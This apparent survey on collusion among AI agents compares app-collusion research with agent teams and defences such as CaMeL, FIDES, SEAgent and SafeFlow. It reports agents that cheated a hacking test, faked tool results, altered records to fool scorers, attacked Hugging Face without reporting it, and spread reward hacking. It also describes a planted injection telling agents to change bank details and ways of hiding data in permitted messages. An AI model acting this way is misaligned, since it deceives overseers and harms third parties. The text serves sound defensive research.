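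Studies of tool servers also find many partial risks and few complete ones. These servers offer tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) analyzed 12,230 MCP tools and first marked 5,666 as potentially risky. Running the tools confirmed that 1,062 (8.7% of all those analyzed) had at least one of the three capabilities needed for a complete attack. Most had only one, and just two had all three, so a reviewer who looked for a complete attack inside a single tool would have found only those two.

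### Messages without types

DIALDroid could match an intent's action, category and data type against the filters that receiving apps declare. Agents exchange ordinary text instead. A single message may contain a customer's address, a request and an opinion. Any agent that can receive text can act on any of these, so almost every sender is a possible partner for almost every receiver.

The links between tools are just as hard to read from code. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes a scan of 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools. A link arises when a model or a user decides, during a task, to feed one tool's output into another. The first tool's code contains no call to the second, so an ordinary call graph omits the link. Intents posed a similar problem for IccTA, which solved it by inserting the missing call. However, IccTA could usually determine the receiver from the code, whereas a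 model can choose a different receiver each time. The scan also found tools whose safety checks an agent could bypass by using another tool on the same server.

Text can also change what the receiver is willing to do. In another test by Xie and colleagues, an agent had to decide whether to install a harmful skill. On average, five models installed it in 1.1% of trials without a recommendation and in 83.9% when a review skill had endorsed it. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most resistant, but its rate still rose from 0% to 25%.

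The review skill in Xie and colleagues' test passed on no private data and used no dangerous tool. The nearest equivalent on a phone is the confused deputy, but a developer can usually fix that flaw by adding a check on who is calling. The agent in the test already had information about where the endorsement came from, but gave the endorsement too much weight.

### An unplanned message board

The best-documented case of agents using shared state for a harmful purpose occurred in July 2026, after OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to attack a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but they could all install software from the same package repository. Their permission to install packages also let them create folders there, and they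 began writing messages to one another in the folder names.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. Roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and gained access to private data.

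The agents were mainly trying to cheat the test. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness, and many agents turned to the board after concluding that their task was impossible. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to generate the correct flags. They did not simply submit them, because a paper on ExploitGym had led them to expect a scorer that would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained the wrong way. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the flags alone would have been enough.

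Agents then attacked Hugging Face largely in search of information about the scorer. METR had an AI system classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined the attack. The categories overlap:

- 97 mentioned access to the scorer or information about it;
- 89 mentioned task solutions or records of earlier attempts;
- 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour;
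- 21 mentioned helping other agents.

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

The agents put much more effort into deceiving software than into deceiving people. In at least 20% of the transcripts, agents showed a clear interest in altering the record of their actions, and at least 96 transcripts contained faked tool results. The fakes that METR found were small, obvious tests. Whenever agents explained why they wanted to alter the record, they said it was to mislead the automated scorer. Agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks.

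METR found that the agents reasoned only rarely and weakly about avoiding detection by people. In some of the clearest examples, agents gave innocuous descriptions to malicious files and code changes they submitted to Hugging Face. But the agents did not report the attack. Between three and six considered alerting a person to what other agents were doing, and none tried.

An important weakness of this evidence on concealment is that AI agents did most of the analysis. METR had too much material to read by hand, so it used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR noticed that its analyst agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and it could not rule out that the analysts had misled the investigators.

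The board resembles, as a channel, the hidden file on the memory card that Baidu's and Salmonads' libraries used. But a programmer had written that file's name into the libraries, so an analyst could search for it. The agents settled on their meeting place while running, so inspecting their tools before the test would have revealed only a package repository. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

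### Common models and common libraries

A common base model might help agents coordinate, as the shared code in MoPlus helped apps. METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to a single unreleased OpenAI model. The agents often seemed to understand cryptic messages immediately, and METR suggests that instances of similar models, working on similar tasks, may have had enough in common to work out what the messages left out. METR did not test this explanation.

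The comparison is less helpful to an investigator. An analyst could search installation files for the MoPlus code, but nobody can search a model's weights for a routine that makes agents cooperate. Finding MoPlus also narrowed the list of suspects, because most apps did not contain it. A company may run all its agents on the same model, in which case knowing that they share it doesn't help identify which ones are coordinating.

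An installed skill is closer to a library, because an analyst can read its text and scripts and list the agents that have it. But reading the skill doesn't settle what a particular model will do with it, as the results for different models show.

### Testing one agent at a time

AI developers often evaluate agents individually, which can miss coordination between them, just as reviewing apps one by one can miss collusion. Agents pose a further problem because seeing other agents' work can change how they behave.

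*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured this change in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

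Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file listing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether it had been accepted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat in the file was often enough to lead other agents to cheat, and with GPT-4.1 it raised the rate from 9% to 86%.

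Catching the cheat did not fully prevent its spread. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The file did not label any code as accepted. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the others.

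These figures come from a narrow setting. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the agents cheated. The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat.

Vaid's agents did not make an agreement or divide up a task, so they were not colluding in the sense used for apps. But the experiments show that a good result from testing an agent alone may reveal little about how it behaves in a team. An app may also act differently when its partner is installed, but only because a programmer wrote code for that situation. Vaid's agents had the same weights and the same rule against cheating whether they worked alone or together.

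### Unreadable behaviour and unlimited copies

An analyst can read an app's code unless the developer has obscured it. An agent's behaviour depends on its model's weights and the text in its prompt, and an analyst who reads both still cannot reliably predict what the agent will do. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) point out that collusive outcomes are hard to trace to particular weights or training episodes.

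Unlike apps, agents leave a written record of their reasoning and messages. Bosu and colleagues could only guess why a developer had sent a location to another app, whereas METR could read the reasons that agents gave for joining the attack. Those reasons may be incomplete, though. Vaid cites research showing that written reasoning can omit the actual causes of a model's behaviour.

The number of possible participants is also much larger among AI agents. Blasco and colleagues looked for groups of no more than three apps, but an operator can start thousands of copies of an agent at once. The 1,200 agents on the message board form 719,400 pairs and about 287 million triples, and even checking every triple would not be enough to describe a joint effort by 700 agents.

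Android gives each app its own user ID, so a monitor can tell which app is acting, but on the message board any agent could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. METR counted 429 signed messages, and at least 19 agents published the keys needed to check them.

Removing one participant may achieve little. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, and the newer agent became a leading coordinator. Similarly, Idowu and colleagues write that the developer of a banned agent could alter the model slightly and release it under a new name.

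### Who sees the whole exchange?

Android delivers every intent, so a monitor inside the system can see both the sender and the receiver. No single organisation had such a view of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, and Hugging Face had the records of its own servers. The agents also worked through a computing environment that another company's customer was renting, and exchanged some files on outside services. The copy of the main board did not include communication through these other routes, which METR believes was only a small share of the total.

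Tools for detecting app collusion mostly treat the internet as a sink, the end point of a data flow, and do not check whether another app later retrieves the data from a server. This makes sense for stolen contacts, because an app that could both read the contacts and reach a server would not need a partner.

Agents routinely work together through outside servers. One may save a file to an online code repository or add a row to a database, and another may read it an hour later. A tracker that stopped following the data at the first server would miss the connection between the two agents. If it instead treated every shared service as a possible link, it would connect most of the agents in a company.

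### A division of work that nobody designed

In the clearest app cases, someone had written the code in both apps. OpenAI gave its agents no plan for dividing up an attack. They divided the work themselves, and some acted as coordinators. One coordinator sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that METR sampled at random had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator.

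OpenAI's training may have contributed to the behaviour. A researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate with one another in certain cases, but METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose. An investigator of apps can ask what the developer intended, but the answer would not have revealed this attack, because the developer intended the agents to stay apart.

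Agents can also form an alliance when someone offers them the means. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, set up two four-player games, one based on bluffing and one on managing a shared resource. They offered an agent either a private channel to one other player or secret strategic hints for the pair, and stated that this would be unfair to the other two. Ten of the twelve models in the main test accepted both offers at least 98% of the time.

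The two models that refused, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, often accepted when a neutral description did not mention the unfairness. Under that description, Claude took the private channel every time. An alliance also needed the partner's consent. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints, but only 3% of its attempted alliances formed, because it nearly always chose Claude as its partner and Claude declined. These games made the offer explicitly, so the acceptance rates do not measure how often agents would seek such an arrangement at work.

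### Is collusion more than unwanted cooperation?

Researchers disagree about whether "collusion" describes a distinct kind of behaviour among agents or just cooperation that the speaker dislikes. Idowu and colleagues start with a broad definition, "cooperative behavior that is undesired", and list the boundary between harmful collusion and useful cooperation as an unsolved problem.

The argument for this view is that agents use the same skills for useful cooperation and for collusion. Developers want agents to split up large programming tasks, share what they find and follow a coordinator. The agents on the message board did all of this in pursuit of a goal that OpenAI did not want. Human institutions face the same difficulty. An agreement among competing AI companies to slow down for safety would look much like a cartel's agreement to restrict output. On this view, a detector cannot recognise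 collusion from the pattern of cooperation alone.

The opposing view is that collusion has features an observer can identify without consulting anyone's preferences. Zeng and Rudzicz define it by who gains and who loses. Let *C* be the group of cooperating agents, π the way everyone behaves without the secret arrangement, and π′ the way they behave with it. If *U<sup>i</sup>* is the payoff to agent *i*, the arrangement is collusive when it aims to produce

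*U<sup>i</sup>*(π′) > *U<sup>i</sup>*(π) for every *i* in *C*, and *U<sup>i</sup>*(π′) < *U<sup>i</sup>*(π) for every *i* outside *C*.

This definition works well in a game with scores, but elsewhere it can include too much. If a monitoring agent and a security team cooperate to stop a third agent from breaking into a server, they gain at its expense, but few people would call that collusion. To exclude this case, someone has to decide whose losses count, so the definition again depends on preferences.

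Others define collusion as a secret agreement. This definition separates hidden channels from open teamwork, and it makes sense while people can still stop agents whose plans they discover. But METR found little sign that the agents on the board were hiding from people, so a strict test of secrecy might exclude the case that many people now cite as the leading example of agent collusion.

Idowu and colleagues also cite a rule-based definition that fits that case better. In economics, collusion usually means a coordinated departure from prescribed rules to gain an advantage at others' expense. The agents had instructions to use only the specified weakness, and many acknowledged that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

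Asăvoae and colleagues similarly counted a group of apps as colluding only if it carried out a known threat. The list of threats, like any set of rules, reflects what people want to prevent, so those who call collusion unwanted cooperation are right about the source of the standard. But once the rules exist, an analyst can check whether a group has broken them together. The attack on Hugging Face was collusion by that standard. The cheating in Vaid's networks also broke a rule, but the agents picked it up from one another's example without agreeing to cheat.

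## Can permission rules and data-flow tracking be carried over to AI agents?

Suppose a company runs three agents. A support agent reads customer records, which include messages the customers wrote, and sends short case summaries to a notes agent. The notes agent edits a shared file about known faults and their fixes. A web agent reads that file and posts help articles on the company's public website. No agent alone can publish a customer's record, because the support agent cannot post to the website and the other two cannot open the records.

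### Checking the tool grants before deployment

The Prolog rules for apps need only two kinds of facts: what each app can access, and which channels it can send and receive on. The company can take the same facts from its agents' configuration:

```
access(support_agent, customer_records).
send(support_agent, case_messages).
receive(notes_agent, case_messages).
send(notes_agent, shared_notes).
receive(web_agent, shared_notes).
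access(web_agent, post_to_web).
```

If `customer_records` counts as sensitive information and `post_to_web` as a way to send information out, the rule for pairs finds nothing. The support agent can open the records and the web agent can post, but information passes from one to the other only through the notes agent, which can do neither. The recursive rule follows chains, so it finds the route from the support agent through the notes agent to the web agent and reports that the three have collusion potential.

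As with apps, this shows only what the agents can do. The company wants this route to exist because the help articles depend on it. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) defines a similar test, a "collusion predicate" that checks for capabilities assigned separately to agents that can influence one another. The paper likewise does not claim that every match is a workflow in use.

The check also depends on a complete list of channels. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left messages in the folder names of a package repository, and an engineer listing channels beforehand would probably not have thought of that.

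### Rules that limit one agent at a time

The best-known permission rules for agents restrict which capabilities a single agent may combine. They are meant to limit the damage from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, such as an email, and the model obeys them. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of three very similar properties within a session, though its third also includes changing state, such as editing a file. Under this rule, an agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as a person's approval.

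Judged by their own tools, the three agents all pass:

| Agent | Reads untrusted text | Reaches private data | Changes state or communicates externally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | yes | yes | no |
| Notes | no | no | yes |
| Web | no | no | yes |

But a customer could write a complaint that includes an instruction to publish other customers' addresses. The support agent might copy the instruction and the addresses into its summary, the notes agent might file them, and the web agent might post them. A company that checks each agent separately repeats the app store's mistake of not reviewing what they can do together.

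*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) tested this on a team of five agents that pays a firm's invoices. One agent reads suppliers' emails, and the others check the invoices, approve them, pay them and coordinate the work. Alhindi's check draws an arrow from one agent to another if the second can read what the first writes, whether in a message or through a shared tool. The team breaks the Rule of Two if untrusted text and private data can both reach the same agent along these arrows, and that agent can change state or send something out.

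All five agents followed the rule individually, but four broke it as members of the team. The company's three agents would break it too, because customers' text and private data can both reach the notes agent and the web agent, both of which can change something.

Alhindi then ran the invoice team 40 times with a malicious email in the mailbox. The email contained a genuine invoice and a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The note reached the coordinating agent in 23 runs, and the agent changed the account in 7 of those. No money went to the attacker, because the team had already approved each invoice with the old account. The test covers one email, one model and a team that Alhindi designed, but it confirms that text can travel the route the check predicted.

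The team of agents ran on seL4, a small operating system kernel that blocks any call or message not listed in the system's specification. The check uses the same specification, so an agent cannot open a route that the check does not cover. However, seL4's security proofs do not cover timing channels. The method also requires the team's membership to be fixed before it starts, so it would not suit agents that create other agents as they work.

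According to *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), the underlying problem is that organisations authorise individual agents but need assurance about the whole population. In one of its examples, none of four components permitted a violation alone, but two of the six pairs and every group of three did. In both of those pairs, the two components were approved by different offices.

Checking the whole team fixes this problem, but the Rule of Two still flags a team only if untrusted text can reach it, and collusion does not require such text. If the customer records contained no text from customers, Alhindi's check would pass the three agents. Agents that coordinated a leak on their own initiative would need only access to the private data and a way to send it outside. The access-send-receive rules would flag the three agents whether or not the records contained customer text.

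### Watching the routes while agents work

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies two concepts from Android research, the confused deputy and collusion, to AI agents and introduces a monitor called SEAgent. Like XManDroid, SEAgent keeps a live graph of which components have communicated with each other, and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden path. One of its policies forbids any path from a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data to a tool that sends email.

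Suppose the company adopts the same policy for posting to the web, and the notes agent sends its notes to the web agent as a message. The graph then links the records to the support agent, the support agent to the notes agent, and the notes agent to the web agent. When the web agent tries to post, the path matches the policy and SEAgent blocks the call. But the three agents in the example share a file. Ji and colleagues' rules for building the graph link each agent to its own tool calls, but not a call that writes a file to a later call that reads it. The company would have to add that link itself.

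Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the data an agent's tools return. The agent's tasks are set in four simulated environments, which cover an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack messaging. Attacks succeeded in 39% of cases against an unprotected agent and in none with SEAgent. On a separate set of harmless tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked only two. The evidence for groups of agents is much more limited, consisting of a case study in which a search agent tells another agent to unlock the front door. Ji and colleagues also assume that agents exceed their privileges only when an attacker's input prompts them to.

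Permissions are also coarse, even when an operator assigns them carefully. When Alhindi gave an agent only the functions that each AgentDojo task required, the attack success rate fell from 48% to 7% in the banking and Slack environments. The attacks that still succeeded used only functions the task needed. An agent that pays bills must be able to send money, and that permission does not restrict who receives the money. Similarly, the web agent must be able to post, and whether a post is harmful depends on its content.

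### How labels work, and how CaMeL applies them

Information-flow control is closely related to taint tracking, but its labels can express more than "sensitive", and a policy checks them before each action. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a label has two parts: whether the data is trusted, and who may read it. If *S<sub>x</sub>* is the set of people who may read *x*, then for a text based on both *x* and *y*,

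*S<sub>xy</sub>* = *S<sub>x</sub>* ∩ *S<sub>y</sub>*.

If support and billing staff may read a customer's record, and support staff and engineers may read a fault report, only support staff may read a summary of both. The summary is untrusted if either the record or the fault report is. A tool may send the summary to an audience *R* only if every member of *R* may read it, that is, if *R* ⊆ *S<sub>xy</sub>*.

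Debenedetti and colleagues used labels of this kind in CaMeL, a system they introduced in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL has two language models and an interpreter, a program that runs the plan one of the models writes. CaMeL was designed for a single agent, so suppose for now that one agent does all three jobs and an employee asks it to record and publish the fault in case 4471. The plan might be:

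```
1  record = read_record(4471)
2  fault  = quarantined_model("What is the fault?", record)
3  append_to_notes(fault)
4  post_to_web(fault)
```

1. The planner model writes these lines from the employee's request alone. It never sees the record, so instructions hidden there cannot change the plan.
2. The interpreter runs line 1 and tags the record with its source and its permitted readers, the support staff.
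3. In line 2, a quarantined model reads the record. It has no tools and can only return a value. The interpreter gives that value, `fault`, the record's tags.
4. Before line 3, a policy compares the readers of the notes with the permitted readers of `fault`. If only support staff can open the notes, it allows the call.
5. Before line 4, the policy makes the same comparison. The public may not read `fault`, so it denies the call.

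Keeping the planner away from the record protects the order of the steps but not the values used in them. Ji and colleagues showed this in a simulated smart home, where the owner asked CaMeL to use the ID in a recent message to let a daughter in. An attacker had added a false ID to the message, so CaMeL followed the correct plan but gave the attacker access. A policy that accepted only IDs from trusted sources would have stopped the attack, but it would also have blocked the owner's legitimate request.

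CaMeL can also miss implicit flows, in which a program's choice of branch leaks information. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch the program takes, the same gap TaintDroid had. They also describe a leak in the code around the interpreter. Whether a policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, and an untracked loop lets the program try again, revealing another bit each time.

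### FIDES: hiding data from the planner only when necessary

CaMeL's planner writes its plan before seeing any data. FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner choose each step after the previous one has run, as agents normally do. FIDES therefore has to control what the planner sees along the way.

FIDES keeps a label for the planner's context, meaning all the text given to the model. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context has, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool without reading the contents, for example to copy `#record_0` into the notes. FIDES then looks up the contents and their label, and checks the call against the policy before making it.

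Some tasks require the planner to use information from the hidden data. It can use a quarantined model to read the variable and store the answer in a new variable, or it can open the variable itself. Opening the variable gives the context the more restrictive label, which may prevent later actions. Costa and colleagues' main policy for actions with serious consequences requires the decision to come from a trusted context. A separate policy compares readers as in the formula above.

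The guarantee covers data that the program copies or computes with, but not what an observer could infer from the order of the agent's tool calls. Costa and colleagues point out that TaintDroid made the same compromise between security and usability. Stopping such implicit flows completely would mean forbidding an agent from making almost any visible call after it had read a secret.

### How many tasks the agents could still do

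Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary planner on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. The first four numeric columns show the percentage of tasks completed without attacks, and the last shows how many attacks succeeded in separate runs.

| System | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary planner with labels and policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
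| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

The policies stopped every attack, with or without hidden variables. The variables helped the agent remain useful, but its average completion rate across the four environments still fell from 84% to 50%. Many of the tasks the agent could no longer complete were ones the policies were meant to block. In banking, for example, many tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which looks exactly like obeying a prompt injection.

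The zeros depend on two decisions by the researchers. First, they marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, but a company would not know which fields future attacks will use. Second, they inspected the attacks that AgentDojo had scored as successful and discounted some, including three against FIDES, because the policy had blocked the action or because they did not consider the result a real injection.

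Other researchers' tests of CaMeL show similar security but a greater loss of usefulness. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack. *Kairos* (2026) reports that 0.4% of attacks succeeded and CaMeL completed 40% of tasks, compared with 28% and 87% for an undefended agent. Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policies halved its usefulness in banking. All three groups were promoting systems of their own, and such scores vary with the underlying model, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the groups' agreement that the loss of usefulness is large.

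The systems can also be expensive to run. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compares them on 17 tasks that involve operating a computer. CaMeL used about 1.6 times as much input text as an undefended agent and cost $5.40, while FIDES used about 29 times as much and cost $76.

### What changes when the planner itself is a suspect

CaMeL and FIDES were designed to stop prompt injection, and their developers did not test them on agents that coordinate. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that work of this kind assumes the user, the planner's model and the tools are trustworthy. In collusion, the planners themselves may cause the harm.

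Some of the protection would still work. If the support agent's planner tried to send a record to the website, the record would still have its label, and the policy would block the post whatever the planner intended. But keeping the planner away from hostile text would achieve nothing, since the planner would be acting on its own plan. Trust labels would not help much either, because a message that one colluding agent wrote to another from trusted data would count as trusted. A planner could also deliberately leak information through implicit flows, for example by choosing which of two harmless articles to post based on what a record contained.

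### Over-tainting

A taint tracker for ordinary code can show which variables depend on the user's contacts. It can't separate the parts of a language model's response this way, because each word may depend on anything in the model's context. Costa and colleagues therefore give each response the combined label of everything the model was given to produce it.

In the example, the notes agent gets the customer's label when it reads its first case summary. If it then corrects the company's opening hours in the shared notes, the correction also gets the label. When the web agent reads the notes, its context gets the label too, and the policy then stops it from posting anything, including the opening hours. This is called over-tainting, or label creep. TaintDroid had a mild form of it when one labelled phone number spread its label to unrelated data, but with agents it is the normal result of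 cautious labelling.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured how labels for sensitive data spread through groups of agents. They simulated more than 9,000 random tasks without language models. Each agent kept every label it acquired, and the researchers calculated the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or came after the agent had acquired the sensitive label.

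An agent that only relays data for others still acquires the data's label, so groups with more direct links lost less usefulness (the correlation between link density and loss was −0.96). Using more agents also helped, because each agent's context collected fewer labels, but in densely linked groups the number of links to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive tools to a few specialised agents reduced the loss further. No arrangement eliminated the loss, even when every agent had exactly the direct links that the task required.

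The company could apply this by using one notes agent for customer cases and another for general information, so that the opening hours never mix with the records. The articles about faults would still be blocked, because they have to draw on the cases.

### Separate contexts, fixed answers and reviewed release

Hidden variables and quarantined models reduce over-tainting by keeping sensitive text out of the main context. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) goes further by letting a separate subagent use tools after it has read untrusted data, subject to the label rules. The subagent returns a sealed answer, which the outer agent can pass on but cannot read without taking on the answer's label. Under this design, the notes agent would start a fresh context for each case so that one customer's label did not spread to the next note.

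The operator can also restrict an answer to a few fixed values. FIDES labels answers by how much information they can hold, from a yes or no, to a choice from a list, to free text. For example, the support agent might pass on only whether a complaint concerns fault A, B or C. A policy could accept this answer for a later step while rejecting free text from the same record, because three options leave little room for an address or a hidden instruction. A colluding agent could still spread a secret over many such answers. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo test because most of the tasks did not need it.

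Alhindi used the same idea to fix the invoice team. A small program with no language model replaced the agent that read emails, and passed on only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 runs, the attacker's note never reached an agent. This works when the team needs only a few fields, but it would not help an agent that has to summarise a complaint.

Policies for fixed answers and approval by a person are both forms of declassification, which is deliberately loosening a label so that data can go where the original label would not allow. The equivalent step for untrusted data is called endorsement. In the example, an employee could read a finished help article, confirm that it contains nothing about a customer and mark it as public, so that the web agent could post it. Garby and colleagues require the programmer to write each endorsement as an explicit step in the code,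 so that an auditor can find them all.

An agent that can remove data labels can bypass the restrictions they impose, so the support agent should not be able to release its own summaries. A person could review them, but people tire of warnings, and Meta gives the example of a user who confirms one without thinking. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes an automated alternative, in which a separate model call receives only the relevant records and the proposed output and decides whether to release it. This costs less than human review, but it replaces a fixed rule with another model's judgment, and a colluding agent might be able to disguise the data.

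Other researchers have tried to make the labels more precise. Costa and colleagues cite a method that works out which messages influenced a response, then generates the response again from those messages alone, so that the new response needs only their labels. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tracks content that an attacker may control. It labels new text only if such content contributed to it, and attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes labels that estimate how much information an output contains about its source. The last two approaches could let more harmless work through. But a company that used such methods to protect private data would be relying on an estimate, and an agent trying to leak the data would have a reason to hide where its text came from.

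### Labels that follow data from agent to agent

CaMeL and FIDES track data within one agent's work. But the company needs the label on a customer's record to stay attached to the data as it moves through the message to the notes agent, into the shared file and on to the web agent that reads the file. Several systems from 2026 try to do this.

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the example. It covers a chain in which one agent retrieves sensitive data, another rewrites it and a third sends it out. SafeFlow copies labels along every message and handover, and a model's explanation can never remove a label. It holds back irreversible actions, such as posting, until it has checked the path that led to them. An action goes ahead only if the task requires it and its target is authorised.

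On four benchmarks of harmful tasks, SafeFlow reduced the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%. Agents still completed about 91% of harmless tasks, compared with 95% without it. The best of the three competing defences let 27.5% of attacks succeed. These figures are more relevant to collusion than most because the harm in these tasks can come from the division of work itself as well as from injected text. But SafeFlow uses a language model to assign the labels, and rewording the requests with known techniques for evading safety training raised the attack success rate to as much as 32.3%. Dai and colleagues tested workflows of only 3 to 10 steps, far smaller than the group that attacked Hugging Face.

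For shared files, *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a ledger that records where the data in a workspace came from. An agent that reads a file takes on the labels of any data another agent wrote there, so two agents cannot remove a label by passing a secret through a file. The researchers also tried to limit over-tainting by labelling trust and sensitivity separately, with four levels of trust. Their system blocked all 12 attacks and rejected none of 12 harmless coding workflows, while a simple on-or-off label rejected 10 of the harmless ones. The test was small, and the researchers were evaluating their own design.

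An agent's memory needs similar treatment, because a note may outlast the session in which the agent wrote it. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches the label to the memory entry, and warns that under some earlier schemes anyone who can write to the memory can also change its labels. Colluding agents would often have that access. *AgentKernel* (2026) keeps each agent's memory private unless someone explicitly shares it, and never shares highly sensitive entries automatically. If the company followed this rule, the case summaries would not enter the shared notes until someone authorised it.

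Even a label that follows every message can fail when harmless items become sensitive in combination. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tests cases in which no single agent can see a private fact, but someone who questions several agents can work it out. For example, one help article might mention a fault in a wheelchair lift, and another a repair visit to a particular village. Both could properly be public, so under the rule for readers the combined text would be public too, even though it might identify a customer. To prevent this, someone would have to anticipate the combination and write a rule for it.

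## When does learned or hidden coordination defeat dependency tracking?

Suppose the company labels every customer record, and the label follows the data through the support agent's summaries, the shared notes and the web agent's posts. Its agents could still coordinate in three ways. People often discuss all three together as hidden collusion, but each one defeats a different part of the system:

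| How the agents coordinate | What the tracker records | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| They hide information in a permitted message | The flow, with its label | The reviewer who reads the message and releases it |
| They use a channel the tracker does not cover | Nothing | The list of channels |
| They send no message for the purpose | Only legitimate links | The assumption that coordination needs a forbidden flow |

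The support agent might hide a customer's address in the wording of an ordinary case summary, or leave it somewhere the company never thought of as a channel. Agents might also coordinate their actions because they have the same training, or because each reacts to what the others do in public.

*A Survey of Collusion Risk in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* divides the subject differently, by how agents reach an understanding. Its categories are tacit coordination, cartels that agents form in natural language, and concealed collaboration. A cartel negotiated in plain English over a monitored channel is easy to track because the operator has the messages and can read them.

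### A hidden message keeps its label

Over-tainting makes agents less useful, but it helps here because the tracker doesn't have to find the address. The support agent opened the customer's record, so its summary gets the customer's label whether the address appears in plain words, disguised or not at all. The policy then stops the web agent from posting the summary.

Dependency tracking can fail when an employee reviews a help article and marks it as public, because the employee can judge only the visible meaning. If an agent has hidden the address in the article, the employee removes a correct label from text that still contains the data. An automated reviewer can make the same mistake, and so can a tracker that drops a label because it estimates that the data had no influence on the text.

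How much data can leave this way depends on how much freedom the agent has in its wording. If a task has 16 equally acceptable answers, and the reviewer would approve any of them, the choice among them can carry log<sub>2</sub> 16 = 4 bits. A phone's location took up 64 bits in the earlier example. With 8 more bits so that the receiver can check for errors, it comes to 72 bits, which would need

72 ÷ 4 = 18 messages.

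Real choices are rarely so even. Suppose honest agents give one of the 16 answers 85% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. An agent that wants its answers to follow the same pattern has less room, and the limit is the Shannon entropy of the answers,

*H* = −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each answer. That comes to about 1.2 bits per message, so the location would need about 60 messages. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) proves, for simplified mathematical sources of text, that a sender can approach this limit without changing the statistics of the text at all.

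The company can limit how much an agent leaks by restricting it to fixed answers. If the support agent can report only fault A, B or C, each report carries at most log<sub>2</sub> 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, so by the same arithmetic the location would need 46 reports. Ten reports could carry just under 16 bits, which is too little for a location but enough for a four-digit PIN.

### The prisoners and the warden

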